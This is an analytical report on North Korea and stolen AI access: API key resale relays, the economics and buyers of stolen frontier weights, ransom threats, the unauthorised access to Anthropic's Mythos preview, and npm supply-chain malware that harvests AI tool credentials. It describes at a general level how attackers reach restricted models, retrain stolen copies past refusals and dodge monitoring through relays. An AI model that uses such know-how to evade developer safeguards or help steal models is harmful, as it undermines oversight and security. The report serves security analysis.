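Owners can cancel a stolen key at any time, so quick detection matters. A thief who could run up $100,000 in charges in a day would lose most of the income if the owner noticed within an hour. Companies can set alerts for unusual usage or accept requests only from their own computers. According to Okta, some AI providers automatically log out users whose accounts seem to have been hijacked and remove their payment cards.

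Relays reduce their risk by spreading requests over many accounts. They can also use each account lightly, so that it looks more like a normal customer's, but then they need even more accounts to earn a large income. A thief has to choose between earning money quickly and keeping the key for longer.

Once customers have used the access, however, the owner cannot recover it. A stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze stolen coins weeks after a theft, but an AI company cannot take back answers it has already sent. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting their money back. The thief can therefore keep the proceeds of a sale even if the owner cancels the key the next day.

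### Whether North Korea is selling access

None of these markets has a known North Korean supplier. Cohen and Fogel traced silver.inc to a person using the name "Hecker", whose greeting appeared on its administration page, but they did not connect that person to a government. Unit 42 on relays, Okta on infostealers and credit fraud, and Qian on the Chinese market do not name North Korea as a seller either.

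North Koreans are easier to identify as users of AI than as sellers of access to it. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) found that IT workers relied on AI tools to invent job applicants and hold several jobs at once. These workers need to use AI services under false identities, so they could be buying access from relays without supplying the relays with stolen keys or credits.

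North Korean hackers could also be selling stolen keys without investigators knowing. A company that traces charges on its bill to a relay usually can't see who sold the key or whether several people had copies of it. Supply-chain attacks, in which hackers tamper with software that their victims trust, make the seller even harder to identify. For example, the attacks on the Axios and Mastra software packages could have exposed many developers' keys without leaving evidence of later sales.

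But a group that sold keys regularly would need a way to record which ones worked and to pay the people who found them. HexagonalRodent's management page tracks wallets, and no one has published evidence of a similar system for keys.

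## The view that frontier weights could be sold or held to ransom

A thief could sell a stolen model for far less than it cost to make and still earn a large profit. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The security researcher Sella Nevo told 80,000 Hours that a serious hacking operation by a capable state might have a budget of up to $10 million.

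No published author seems to argue that North Korea in particular would steal weights to sell them. *AI Security Priorities* comes closest. In a discussion of insider threats, it describes North Koreans getting American technology jobs under false identities and calls model weights "potentially worth billions", but doesn't suggest that North Korea would sell them. Nevo's examples of states with many skilled hacking groups are Russia and China. Recorded Future discusses North Korea, but as a user of advanced AI. The case that North Korea would sell stolen weights therefore combines general research on model theft with the country's record of theft.

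### What the owner of a copy can do

A developer that offers a model through an API can monitor customers' requests, close their accounts and train the model to refuse dangerous tasks. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own computers avoids the monitoring and account closures, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Nevo says people learned how easy this is from Llama, a Meta model that leaked in 2023.

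Privacy matters most to buyers with secrets of their own. An army would not want an American company to see its plans, but it could safely give them to a model on its own computers. It could also retrain the model on classified documents.

Anyone who owns a copy of the weights also can't be cut off from the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The order followed suspected Chinese access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, though David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed Anthropic's refusal to fix a flaw in the models' safeguards. The cut-off was temporary, but any foreign government that relies on a rented American model runs the same risk. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights. Anthropic's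 chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this point about open-weight models in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, and it applies equally to stolen ones.

The buyer also avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, though RAND thinks the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

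*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind a model. Banerjee expects a thief to learn little beyond the architecture, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents, which the thief could then ask the model about.

A buyer has other ways to get something close to a model already on sale, such as a relay service or a good open-weight model, but there may be no such alternative to one that its developer keeps private. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. It later described Mythos as "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers", according to Gizmodo.

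Stealing frontier weights would be difficult. They can take up terabytes, so a developer is more likely to notice someone copying them than copying a password. Anthropic blocks most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). Developers can also keep the weights on a few guarded servers and let staff use a model without letting them read the whole file. People with full access remain a weakness. Nevo calculates that if a company gave 50 employees full access and was 98% sure that each would not leak the weights, there would be only a 37% chance that none of them would. A North Korean using a false identity could in principle be one of the 50, but a new remote employee is unlikely to get full access.

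In the two best-known leaks, of Llama and of a model called Miqu from the French developer Mistral AI, the developer had given the files to outsiders, and someone put them online for free. Neither leak involved a break-in. There may have been thefts that the public doesn't know about, because US law does not always require AI companies to report security incidents (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

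### The possible buyers

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one terabyte of weights would take at least 13. Two standard eight-chip servers would be enough, with a little memory left over for the model to work in. A government ministry or a rich criminal gang could probably obtain two servers, or several more for a larger model.

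That would be enough for a small group of users, but a company with millions of customers needs many thousands of chips. RAND estimated the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, $1 million would buy more than 200 billion tokens, though a buyer with smuggled chips would probably pay more. Nevo can therefore call the running cost negligible, even though a company that serves the public may spend more on running a model than on training it.

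| Buyer | Main use | Hardware | Main risk | Likely payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI company | Building cheaper models | Enough | US sanctions | Cryptocurrency, or yuan through a broker |
| Chinese army or intelligence agency | Hacking, surveillance, weapons | Enough | A diplomatic crisis | Fuel, goods, political favours |
| Russia | Hacking, surveillance, weapons | Enough for government use | Few new penalties | Fuel, arms technology |
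| Iran | Hacking and defending against it | Unclear | US retaliation | Oil, arms technology |
| Criminal group | Fraud, malware, renting out access | A few servers | Losing money on the purchase | Cryptocurrency |
| The robbed developer | Preventing a leak | Already has it | Prosecution, further demands | Cryptocurrency |

Chinese AI companies have shown the clearest interest in American models. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that distills through an API can collect answers only until the developer closes its accounts. If it had the weights, it could generate as many answers as its own chips allowed.

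An unreleased model would be worth even more to such a company. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that Chinese developers could transfer the abilities of unreleased American models to smaller, cheaper ones. The developers could then get around US limits on chip exports and compete with American companies on price.

But a Chinese company would risk a great deal by buying from North Korea. According to Lawfare, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, responded to reports of distillation in July 2026 by saying that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the Entity List. If distillation could bring such penalties, a company that knowingly paid North Korean intelligence for stolen weights could face worse. It could lose its foreign customers, and banks might refuse to handle its dollar payments.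 Distillation is also easier to deny than buying stolen weights, because developers often distill models legitimately.

**The Chinese army and intelligence agencies** could use a stolen model without making it public. Anthropic has published Amodei's warning about a powerful model trained in secret and given only to the People's Liberation Army for drones and to the Ministry of State Security for surveillance and repression. Amodei was writing about a model that China might train itself, but a stolen one would serve the same purposes. Just Security describes a similar concern that the abilities Chinese companies extract through distillation will reach the country's military and intelligence services.

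These agencies need North Korea less than any other buyer does, because China can steal weights itself. RAND cites a former FBI director who implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea would have something to offer only if it got into a developer that China's own hackers had failed to breach, or if Beijing wanted someone else to take the blame.

Russia is probably the easiest customer for North Korea to deal with. It is already under heavy Western sanctions, so it would face few further penalties if a secret purchase were discovered. It also buys North Korean weapons, and South Korean and Western officials say it pays for them partly with oil and air-defence equipment. The two governments could add a model to this trade without setting up a new way to pay. Russia lacks the chips to compete with American companies for customers, but its intelligence services could run a model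 with far fewer chips than that would take.

Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy stolen weights, which would probably rule out Russia and Iran. This assumption seems too narrow, because the uses Banerjee lists for a stolen model include mass surveillance and weapons development, which a government can want without hoping to lead the world in AI.

**Iran** would have a defensive motive too. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency with offensive hacking, presumably against China and Iran. With its own copy of the model, Iran could look for weaknesses in its networks before the Americans found them. Iran has traded secretly with North Korea before, buying missiles in the 1980s and 1990s. It is less clear how many suitable chips Iran has, or whether it could pay as much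 as Russia or China.

Criminal groups want models that will write malware and fraudulent messages without refusing, but they can already get them cheaply. Versions of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and some sellers offer a private setup for €5,000, according to The Record. The sellers adapt existing models instead of training their own. A gang that paid $100 million for a frontier model and rented it out at €550 (about $637) a year would need about 157,000 subscribers to recover the price in a year, excluding hardware costs.

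Criminals can also use other people's models without paying. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one group built an AI agent that takes over models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. The security firm ReliaQuest finds that the criminal market mostly trades access to existing models, and that most criminals could not afford to build their own. A very large scam or ransomware group might be an exception, but only if it believed a frontier model would greatly increase its income.

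### Whether Beijing would allow a sale

China could probably stop a sale to one of its own companies. But it seems to have left North Korea's laundering brokers alone, even after the MSMT's governments named several of them. The US agencies also allege that the Chinese government may have known about the distillation campaigns, according to International Business Times UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). If China tolerates both, it might also ignore a quiet sale of weights.

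However, brokers embarrass Beijing much less, because it can describe them as private criminals. It would struggle to explain how a leading Chinese AI company came to have an American developer's most valuable file. UN sanctions, which China voted for, require every member state to stop people on its territory from providing money or other resources to the RGB, so a purchase from the RGB would clearly break them. The United States might respond with tighter limits on chips, which could cost China's AI industry more than one stolen model was worth.

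Beijing might also object to North Korea keeping a copy of the weights, which the same hackers could use against Chinese banks and exchanges or sell to Russia. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade, so it could demand the weights instead of bidding for them, and in return supply fuel or continue to leave North Korea's brokers alone. China would probably tolerate a sale if the buyer used the model only in secret, but it would be less likely to tolerate a sale to a company that put the model on the market.

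### Proof, copies and payment

Criminals have already offered AI companies' secrets for sale, though not the weights of a frontier model. CAIS, an American AI safety nonprofit, reports that hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The hacking group TeamPCP advertised about five gigabytes of Mistral's source code for around $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Neither theft has a known link to North Korea.

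TeamPCP said the code covered the training and running of Mistral's models. Mistral confirmed a breach but said the hackers had not reached its core code. When the advertisement appeared, there was no public evidence that the files were genuine, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*.

A seller of weights would face the same problem, because a buyer who receives the whole file to check it no longer needs to pay. North Korea could let the buyer question the model over the internet, but it could fake this by passing the questions to the developer's own service. Some relays already deceive their customers in a similar way. A demonstration would be more convincing if the model was unreleased, since the seller could not have rented it, or if it ran on a computer with no internet connection. Even then, the buyer would need experts to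 judge the model and some assurance that North Korea would hand over the same file. Telegram's guarantee marketplaces are unlikely to have anyone who could inspect a frontier model.

The buyer would also want to be the only customer. TeamPCP promised to sell Mistral's code to a single customer, but nobody could have checked whether it kept a copy. North Korea would also have an incentive to sell a model twice, and its first customer could resell it too. If North Korea broke a promise of exclusivity, China could restrict trade and Russia could stop buying weapons. A private company couldn't punish North Korea in these ways, so it would probably pay less or not buy at all.

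Even a buyer with the only copy would have to avoid detection. If it offered the model to the public, the developer could identify it by testing for a secret phrase, as Banerjee suggests. The buyer might also worry about what else the developer had trained the model to do, or whether the North Koreans had altered it. An intelligence agency that wanted to use the model on classified material would have to check it carefully first.

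Payment would be easier for North Korea to arrange than for an ordinary criminal. Its brokers work in the United Arab Emirates, China and Russia, according to DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats*, and Kudelski Security describes front companies in China, Russia, Africa and Southeast Asia. Instead of money, North Korea could also accept fuel, machinery, missile parts or a vote at the UN, which a criminal gang could not use. Such a deal would leave no trace on a blockchain and no coins for Tether to freeze.

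The chance to trade stolen weights for missile parts may be the best reason to think that North Korea would sell them when other thieves would not. However, the leadership would have to approve the trade, because a hacking team can't negotiate for missile parts. If managers judge a team by how much cryptocurrency it steals, the team may never propose a trade.

### Demanding a ransom from the developer

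The robbed developer is the one buyer that could easily check that the stolen weights are real. North Korea would only have to send it a small part to compare with its own copy. The developer also knows better than anyone what it would lose if a rival got the model.

North Korea could threaten to publish the weights or sell them. TeamPCP tried both with Mistral, inviting the company to buy back its code and saying it would release everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. Publication would hurt a developer badly, because other companies could run the model without paying to train it. But it would also end North Korea's chance of selling the weights to anyone else, so the threat is most believable when there is no other buyer.

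Hackers can also threaten to destroy a developer's own copy of its weights. Mascellino (2026) reports in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* that an operation called JadePuffer used ransomware built to destroy AI model files. Hackers making this threat would not need to move terabytes of data out of the developer's network. It would work best against a small company with poor backups, or one in the middle of a training run. A leading developer that keeps protected copies of its weights could restore them and refuse to pay.

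If North Korea did have a copy, paying a ransom would not make the developer safe. When police took over the servers of the LockBit ransomware group in 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid to have it deleted. North Korea could take the ransom and still sell the weights to Russia a month later. If the developer paid at all, it would probably be to gain time, perhaps to release a better model that made the stolen one less valuable.

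An American developer could not lawfully pay North Korea without a licence from the US Treasury. In its 2021 advisory on ransomware, the Treasury said it would review applications to pay people under sanctions with a presumption of denial. It can also fine a company up to twice the value of the payment, even if the company did not know whom it was paying. A company that paid knowingly could face criminal charges. Developers elsewhere have little more freedom, because the UN sanctions on the RGB also bind countries such as France, where Mistral is based.

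North Korea could pose as an ordinary criminal gang to make payment seem less risky. The disguise might not last, since the FBI took only five days to blame North Korea for the Bybit theft. A developer that had lost its most valuable model would almost certainly call the FBI before paying, partly because the Treasury treats prompt reporting as a reason for leniency. Once the FBI suspected North Korea, the developer's lawyers, insurers and cryptocurrency brokers would all have reason to refuse to help with the payment.

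## The view that North Korea wants AI as a tool, not as merchandise

*Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, an essay Recorded Future published in April 2026, argues that North Korea could profit from AI without selling it, by using it to steal more cryptocurrency. The essay says North Korea doesn't need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and doesn't need to compete with the United States and China in developing AI. It argues that a 20% to 30% rise in the productivity of North Korea's hackers would be enough.

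AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do some of the skilled work of breaking into a cryptocurrency exchange. Hackers could then complete more break-ins in the same working hours, and a beginner could do the work of an experienced colleague. The hackers would sell the extra coins to the brokers they already use. North Korea would not have to prove to a buyer that a stolen model was genuine or promise them the only copy.

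The MSMT estimated that cryptocurrency theft supplied about a third of the state's foreign currency in 2024, so the essay exaggerates when it describes cyber-enabled theft as the entire source. But the argument still works as long as theft is a large source of income.

### The unauthorised access to Mythos

Recorded Future was responding to an incident at Anthropic that month. Anthropic had offered its new Mythos model to only about 40 companies so that they could fix security flaws before attackers exploited them, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). The model was very good at finding such flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox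 browser.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced its release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from its knowledge of Anthropic's past practices and from information that other hackers had stolen from the training-data company Mercor. Its members then used Mythos regularly, though not for hacking. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

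Nobody has linked the group to North Korea. Its members sent requests to a model running on systems they didn't control, so Anthropic could cut them off once it found them. They didn't get the weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article.

Recorded Future worries that North Korea could get in the same way. A limited release depends on partner companies, and each partner has its own contractors and security habits. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in, but his only argument was that the forum's members had done it easily.

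The essay describes two other routes to a restricted model. An operative could get a job at a partner company under a false identity, or hackers could tamper with software the partner uses. North Korea has experience with both. For a hacking team that only wants to use a model, any of these routes would be much easier than copying terabytes of weights.

### What a 20% to 30% gain would be worth

Chainalysis estimates that North Korea stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. An increase of 20% to 30% would add $404 million to $606 million, or about $320 million to $485 million after a 20% broker discount. Even the lowest figure is more than three times the $100 million at the bottom of Banerjee's price range for stolen weights, and North Korea would earn it every year.

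Recorded Future doesn't explain where the 20% to 30% comes from, so it is better to treat it as an assumption than as a forecast. If an operation takes about five months, as the Binance one did, a team would need to cut three and a half to five weeks from each to fit 20% to 30% more into a year.

That seems possible if AI does much of the research and writing. But the hackers spent part of those five months waiting for an engineer to look for a new job and go through several interviews. AI can't make a victim reply sooner, though it could help a team approach more victims at once. There may have been less time to save at Bybit. The essay describes months of patient targeting, but Safe's investigation documents only 17 days, from the infection of the developer's laptop to the theft.

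A larger problem is that income may not rise in proportion to productivity. The Bybit theft made up about three-quarters of the 2025 total, and more productive hackers could not have taken 25% more from a wallet they had already emptied. They would have needed another victim with as much money. The table shows how much the gain depends on which income grows.

| Income that grows | Amount a year | Gain at 20% to 30% |
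|---|---|---|
| All cryptocurrency theft, 2025 | $2.02 billion | $404 million to $606 million |
| Theft in 2025 without Bybit | About $520 million | $104 million to $156 million |
| Theft in 2026 without Binance, to 30 October | About $1.04 billion | $208 million to $312 million |
| IT workers' wages, on CSIS's estimate | $350 million to $800 million | $70 million to $240 million |

The 2026 figures show how much a single theft can matter. The $351.6 million theft from Bitget in September was the year's largest at the time (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*). Five weeks later, the hackers took about 18 times as much from Binance. Stealing 30% more in all their other thefts that year would have added only about 5% of what they took from Binance.

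Over the long run, 25% more attempts with the same chance of success should still bring in about 25% more money. But five thefts account for most of what North Korea has stolen since 2017, so a 25% increase would have meant about one more large theft in nearly a decade. In most years the leadership would see only the smaller gains in the table.

Even the long-term average might rise by less than 25%, because extra attempts would often go to less lucrative targets. North Korea stole more in 2025 with far fewer attacks, which suggests that the choice of victim matters more than the number of attempts. After a very large theft, the launderers also have to find brokers who can handle that many coins.

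The case for AI as a tool is strongest if AI helps the best teams succeed more often against the richest targets, and weaker if it mainly produces more small thefts. If a team had a one-in-ten chance of stealing $1.5 billion and AI raised it to one in eight, the expected income from that operation would rise by $37.5 million.

### How North Korean groups use AI

North Korean hackers already use AI in most of their work. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) came out on 29 October, the day of the Binance theft. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft's report ranks the groups on a four-stage scale and places three at the top stage, where AI is part of the whole operation. One is TraderTraitor, and the other two are connected with the IT worker scheme. Microsoft concludes that people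 still direct the operations.

North Korean IT workers use AI to write résumés, alter their voices and put their own faces on stolen identity documents. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a worker who copied the subtitles from a live interview into a chatbot and used its answers to technical questions. The same day, about 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him for AI development jobs.

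The workers' accomplices abroad use AI too. Okta found them logging in to services that run mock interviews, test résumés against employers' screening software and translate messages for many invented applicants at once. Some used recruiters' software, probably to advertise fake jobs and study real candidates' applications. Okta could see only the logins, so it inferred the purposes from what each service offers.

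**Recruiters and phishing**

In June 2026 TraderTraitor posed as an AI company that analysed blockchains, then as two more invented companies, each with its own web addresses and social media profiles. Microsoft inferred from the speed and range of this work that the group was using AI. It has firmer evidence that Andariel, which it calls Onyx Sleet, did so. It found more than 100 PDF files that Andariel had made to deceive particular targets, and their timestamps showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes.

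**Malware and break-ins.** In March, Microsoft (2026) had seen hackers experimenting with AI agents but not using them on a large scale. By late October, Andariel and another North Korean group were using ARTEX, a free, open-source agent that tests a network's defences by attacking it. The victims' own AI can also help the hackers, as Binance's staff tool did. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* that Google found suspected North Koreans had exploited AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe.

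Elliptic thinks the launderers of the Binance coins relied on ordinary automation, not an AI agent, according to 品傳媒's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Elliptic based this on several patterns. Transactions came at regular intervals and in preset amounts, and the system tried again after a failure. New methods appeared every few hours, with pauses that resembled working hours. The launderers may still have used AI to write the scripts, but blockchain data can't show whether they did.

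### Kimsuky's own models

The espionage group Kimsuky has gone beyond commercial chatbots. In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security company, published an analysis of logs from a server that the group used to control its malware. Someone there had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs that run open-weight models on the user's own computer, where the model's developer can't see the questions or cut off access.

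One database file showed that the user had set up GPT4All to search a collection of documents when answering questions. Genians warns that the group could use this to find valuable information in large amounts of stolen material. The server also held speech-recognition software, which could turn stolen recordings into searchable text, and parts for building AI agents.

The logs contained many Korean-language tutorials but no sign that the group had trained a model. Genians therefore thinks the group was still learning how to fit existing models into its attacks. This is consistent with Microsoft's ranking, which places Kimsuky, under the name Emerald Sleet, lowest of the eight groups.

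Kimsuky still used commercial services. One user typed a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it with Google and pasted the English into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, an American AI coding tool. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* (2026) reports that nobody has independently verified Genians' findings.

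### What AI does for less skilled hackers

HexagonalRodent, the group that sends infected coding tests to developers, shows that AI can help hackers a great deal but may bring in little money. WIRED's *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions*, published in April 2026, drew on Hutchins's research for the security firm Expel. WIRED writes that the group stole as much as $12 million in three months, but that figure is the amount held in the wallets the hackers copied. Hutchins could not establish how much they actually took.

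He did trace money from at least 13 of the wallets to a known North Korean address. That address had received just over $1.1 million since 2023, some of which may have come from other operations.

The evidence that the group relied on AI is much better. The hackers accidentally exposed some of the prompts they had used to get AI tools to write two new programs. They also used AI to build websites for fake companies and create portraits of their executives. Hutchins told WIRED that the hackers could not write code or set up servers themselves. He had previously doubted that AI would make malware much easier to develop, because models tend to reproduce well-known methods that security software can recognise. But the group mostly attacked personal computers, many of which had no such software.

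Hutchins saw North Korean operations use AI to grow rather than to replace the group's workers, because managers could give new recruits a chatbot instead of a team of developers. This would suit a country with many IT workers but few expert hackers.

Even so, HexagonalRodent would make only about $48 million a year if it emptied every wallet. Producing the $404 million gain that Recorded Future describes would take more than eight groups of that size, with about 260 operators in all. North Korea has enough IT workers to try, but the groups would compete for the same victims.

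The hackers' targets also use AI. Several developers asked a chatbot to check the coding test before running it, found the hidden malware and publicly exposed the fake recruiter. The hackers began checking their tests with American AI models before sending them, probably to learn what the models would detect. Some of the productivity the hackers gain from AI therefore goes into keeping up with better-equipped targets.

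### Whether the hackers need a restricted model

North Korean groups use tools that anyone can get for almost everything they are known to do with AI. These include ChatGPT, Cursor, open-weight models and a free hacking agent. If these tools already provide the 20% to 30% gain, the hackers have no reason to break into a frontier developer. Recorded Future partly concedes this, writing that any model as capable as Mythos would be enough.

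Companies can close accounts, but this may only slow the hackers down. Cursor blocked HexagonalRodent's users soon after Hutchins reported them. According to WIRED, Anthropic had said in an August 2025 report that it banned North Korean hackers who intended to use Claude to improve some of the same malware. A banned user can register under another name, buy access from a relay service or run an open-weight model.

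The best reply is that there are stronger tools than these. Developers restrict the models that are most useful for hacking, and monitor and limit what customers can do with the rest. OpenAI said its models had refused HexagonalRodent's more openly malicious requests and had given the group no new abilities, though the hackers gained "speed and scale". A model like Mythos without those limits might find previously unknown flaws in an exchange's software.

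North Korea's hackers may not need software flaws, since they robbed Sky Mavis, Bybit and Binance by deceiving engineers and misusing genuine permissions. A stronger model could still help them after the first deception by finding the quickest way from an engineer's laptop to the system that signs payments. They might also use it against blockchain-based financial services, whose code is often public and controls large sums.

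The advantage would not last long. The companies with early access to Mythos were using it to fix the flaws a hacker would look for. Banerjee also suggests that open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the best closed ones, so a thief who spent half a year stealing a restricted model might gain little over what anyone could download. Using a contractor's login would be faster, but the developer could see the requests and cut off access.

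If North Korea got the weights, it could both use the model and sell copies. But each sale would make it more likely that the developer learned of the theft and warned exchanges. A team earning hundreds of millions of dollars with a secret model would have good reason to keep it secret.

### AI access as a sanctions matter

Recorded Future wants governments to treat North Korea's access to capable AI as a breach of sanctions, much as they already control exports of chips and missile technology. It proposes that the MSMT cover AI access in its reports on how the country evades sanctions.

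A new legal ban would add little in the United States, where companies already need a licence to provide most services to North Korea. Their main difficulty is recognising North Korean customers, who use false names and other people's accounts. MSMT reports could help by describing how those customers get access and which resellers serve them.

The essay's practical advice would probably do more to protect restricted models. It recommends that developers run previews on separate systems, vet each person who gets access, stop using web addresses that outsiders can guess, and plant decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. These steps would have made the Mythos incident harder to carry out, but they would not affect the open-weight models on Kimsuky's server.

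## What North Korean operators have taken and sold besides money

North Korean hackers break into thousands of programmers' computers, many of which hold API keys. The hackers choose which files their malware collects, and those choices give some idea of what they want. It is harder to tell whether they could sell a stolen key or model, but North Korea has been selling other digital goods since at least 2011.

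### The Mastra and Axios attacks

Twice in 2026, North Korean hackers put malicious code into popular packages on npm, a public library of ready-made code. A program that uses one npm package usually depends on many others, and npm installs them all automatically. A hacker who controls a popular package can therefore run code on the computer of anyone who installs or updates it.

Mastra is a set of npm packages for building AI agents. On 17 June, hackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published poisoned versions of more than 140 of them, according to Microsoft (2026). Each poisoned package depended on easy-day-js, an imitation they had made of a widely used package for handling dates. The hackers had published a harmless version of easy-day-js the day before, and replaced it with a harmful one 19 minutes before releasing the poisoned packages. Installing Mastra was then enough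 to run the hackers' code. Microsoft has high confidence that the hackers were Sapphire Sleet, the North Korean group that steals from financial firms.

The code installed a program that checked the victim's browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and copied the browsing history. It also recorded details of the computer, such as its installed applications, then repeatedly contacted the hackers' server for instructions. On some computers, the hackers used the program to install a second backdoor, weaken the antivirus software and gain the highest level of control over Windows.

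Microsoft's report doesn't support the claim, made in some commentaries, that the target was the keys for AI services that developers of AI agents usually have. Its list of what the program collected automatically includes no API keys or AI tools. Microsoft does advise victims to replace their keys, but that is standard advice after hackers have had full control of a computer.

Two details in Microsoft's report leave some doubt. The report refers once to "automated credential theft" without naming the credentials, and one of the security alerts it lists for the attack is called "Possible AI Tools Reconnaissance Detected". The alert's name suggests that Microsoft's software watches for intruders looking for AI tools, but the report doesn't describe the Mastra hackers doing so.

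The list of wallets is better evidence of what the hackers wanted. The program only checked which wallets a victim had, so the hackers probably used the results to choose which computers to explore further. The list of installed applications could also have shown them which victims used an AI coding tool, but they would have had to look for the tool's keys themselves.

The Axios attack, on 31 March, had a much larger potential reach. Axios helps programs exchange data over the web, and programmers download it at least 70 million times a week. The poisoned versions were available for about three hours (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*). At the usual rate, programmers would have downloaded Axios about 1.25 million times in those hours, though many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions.

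The Axios backdoor sent the hackers the computer's name and a list of its running processes, and let them list files and run commands. It had no built-in search for AI keys either. Larsen and colleagues at Google attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group that overlaps with Sapphire Sleet, while Microsoft (2026) attributes it to Sapphire Sleet.

The hackers later published another package, which stole keys for Amazon's cloud, access tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub, and npm settings, according to The Hacker News (2026). An Amazon key can give access to AI models and computing power, but it can also lead to a company's cryptocurrency. The GitHub and npm credentials would be most useful for poisoning more software. Larsen and colleagues expected hackers to use the secrets stolen in this and other recent attacks for more supply-chain attacks, extortion, ransomware and cryptocurrency theft,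 but didn't mention reselling AI access.

According to SC Media's *Amazon attributes axios, debug, chalk NPM attacks to DPRK’s Sapphire Sleet*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has only medium confidence that the same group attacked three other npm packages: debug, chalk and typo-crypto. In September 2025, hackers poisoned debug and chalk with malware that redirected cryptocurrency payments to their own addresses. If Amazon is right, Sapphire Sleet had a way into a vast number of software projects and used it to try to steal cryptocurrency.

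OpenAI was one of the victims of the Axios attack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated job that prepared its Mac apps for release downloaded and ran the poisoned version. The job had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used the certificate to disguise malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded from the order of events that the malware probably hadn't taken the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that the hackers had reached its intellectual property, and said its API keys were not affected.

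North Korean malware had therefore run in part of a frontier developer's release process, apparently without the hackers gaining anything from it. They may not have known it ran there, because jobs of this kind often last only minutes and OpenAI's was one of a huge number of systems that used Axios.

### Malware that looks for AI tools

Other North Korean malware does collect AI credentials. Much of it comes from Contagious Interview, a campaign of fake job interviews that began by December 2022. In March, Microsoft (2026) reported that the campaign's hackers were taking API tokens, cloud credentials, source code and environment files. Programmers often keep keys in these files, so the hackers could get a key for an AI model without looking for one.

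Some versions search for AI tools by name. On 20 March hackers published gemini-ai-checker, an npm package supposedly for checking keys for Google's Gemini models. It looked for the folders of six AI coding tools, including Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, according to VPNCentral's *Fake Gemini npm package steals Claude, Cursor, and other AI tool secrets*, which describes research by Cyber and Ramen. Such folders can contain keys, settings and past conversations. The malware was a version of OtterCookie, which Cisco Talos, a security research group, links to North Korean hackers who pose as employers. The package and two others from the same account were downloaded just over 500 times in total.

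*Lazarus-Linked npm Malware Masquerades as Rollup Polyfills* (Benamou, 2026) describes a similar case from June. The hackers imitated an add-on for Rollup, a tool that prepares code for websites. Their malware copied the folders of Claude, Gemini, Cursor and Windsurf, and the folders that hold credentials for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

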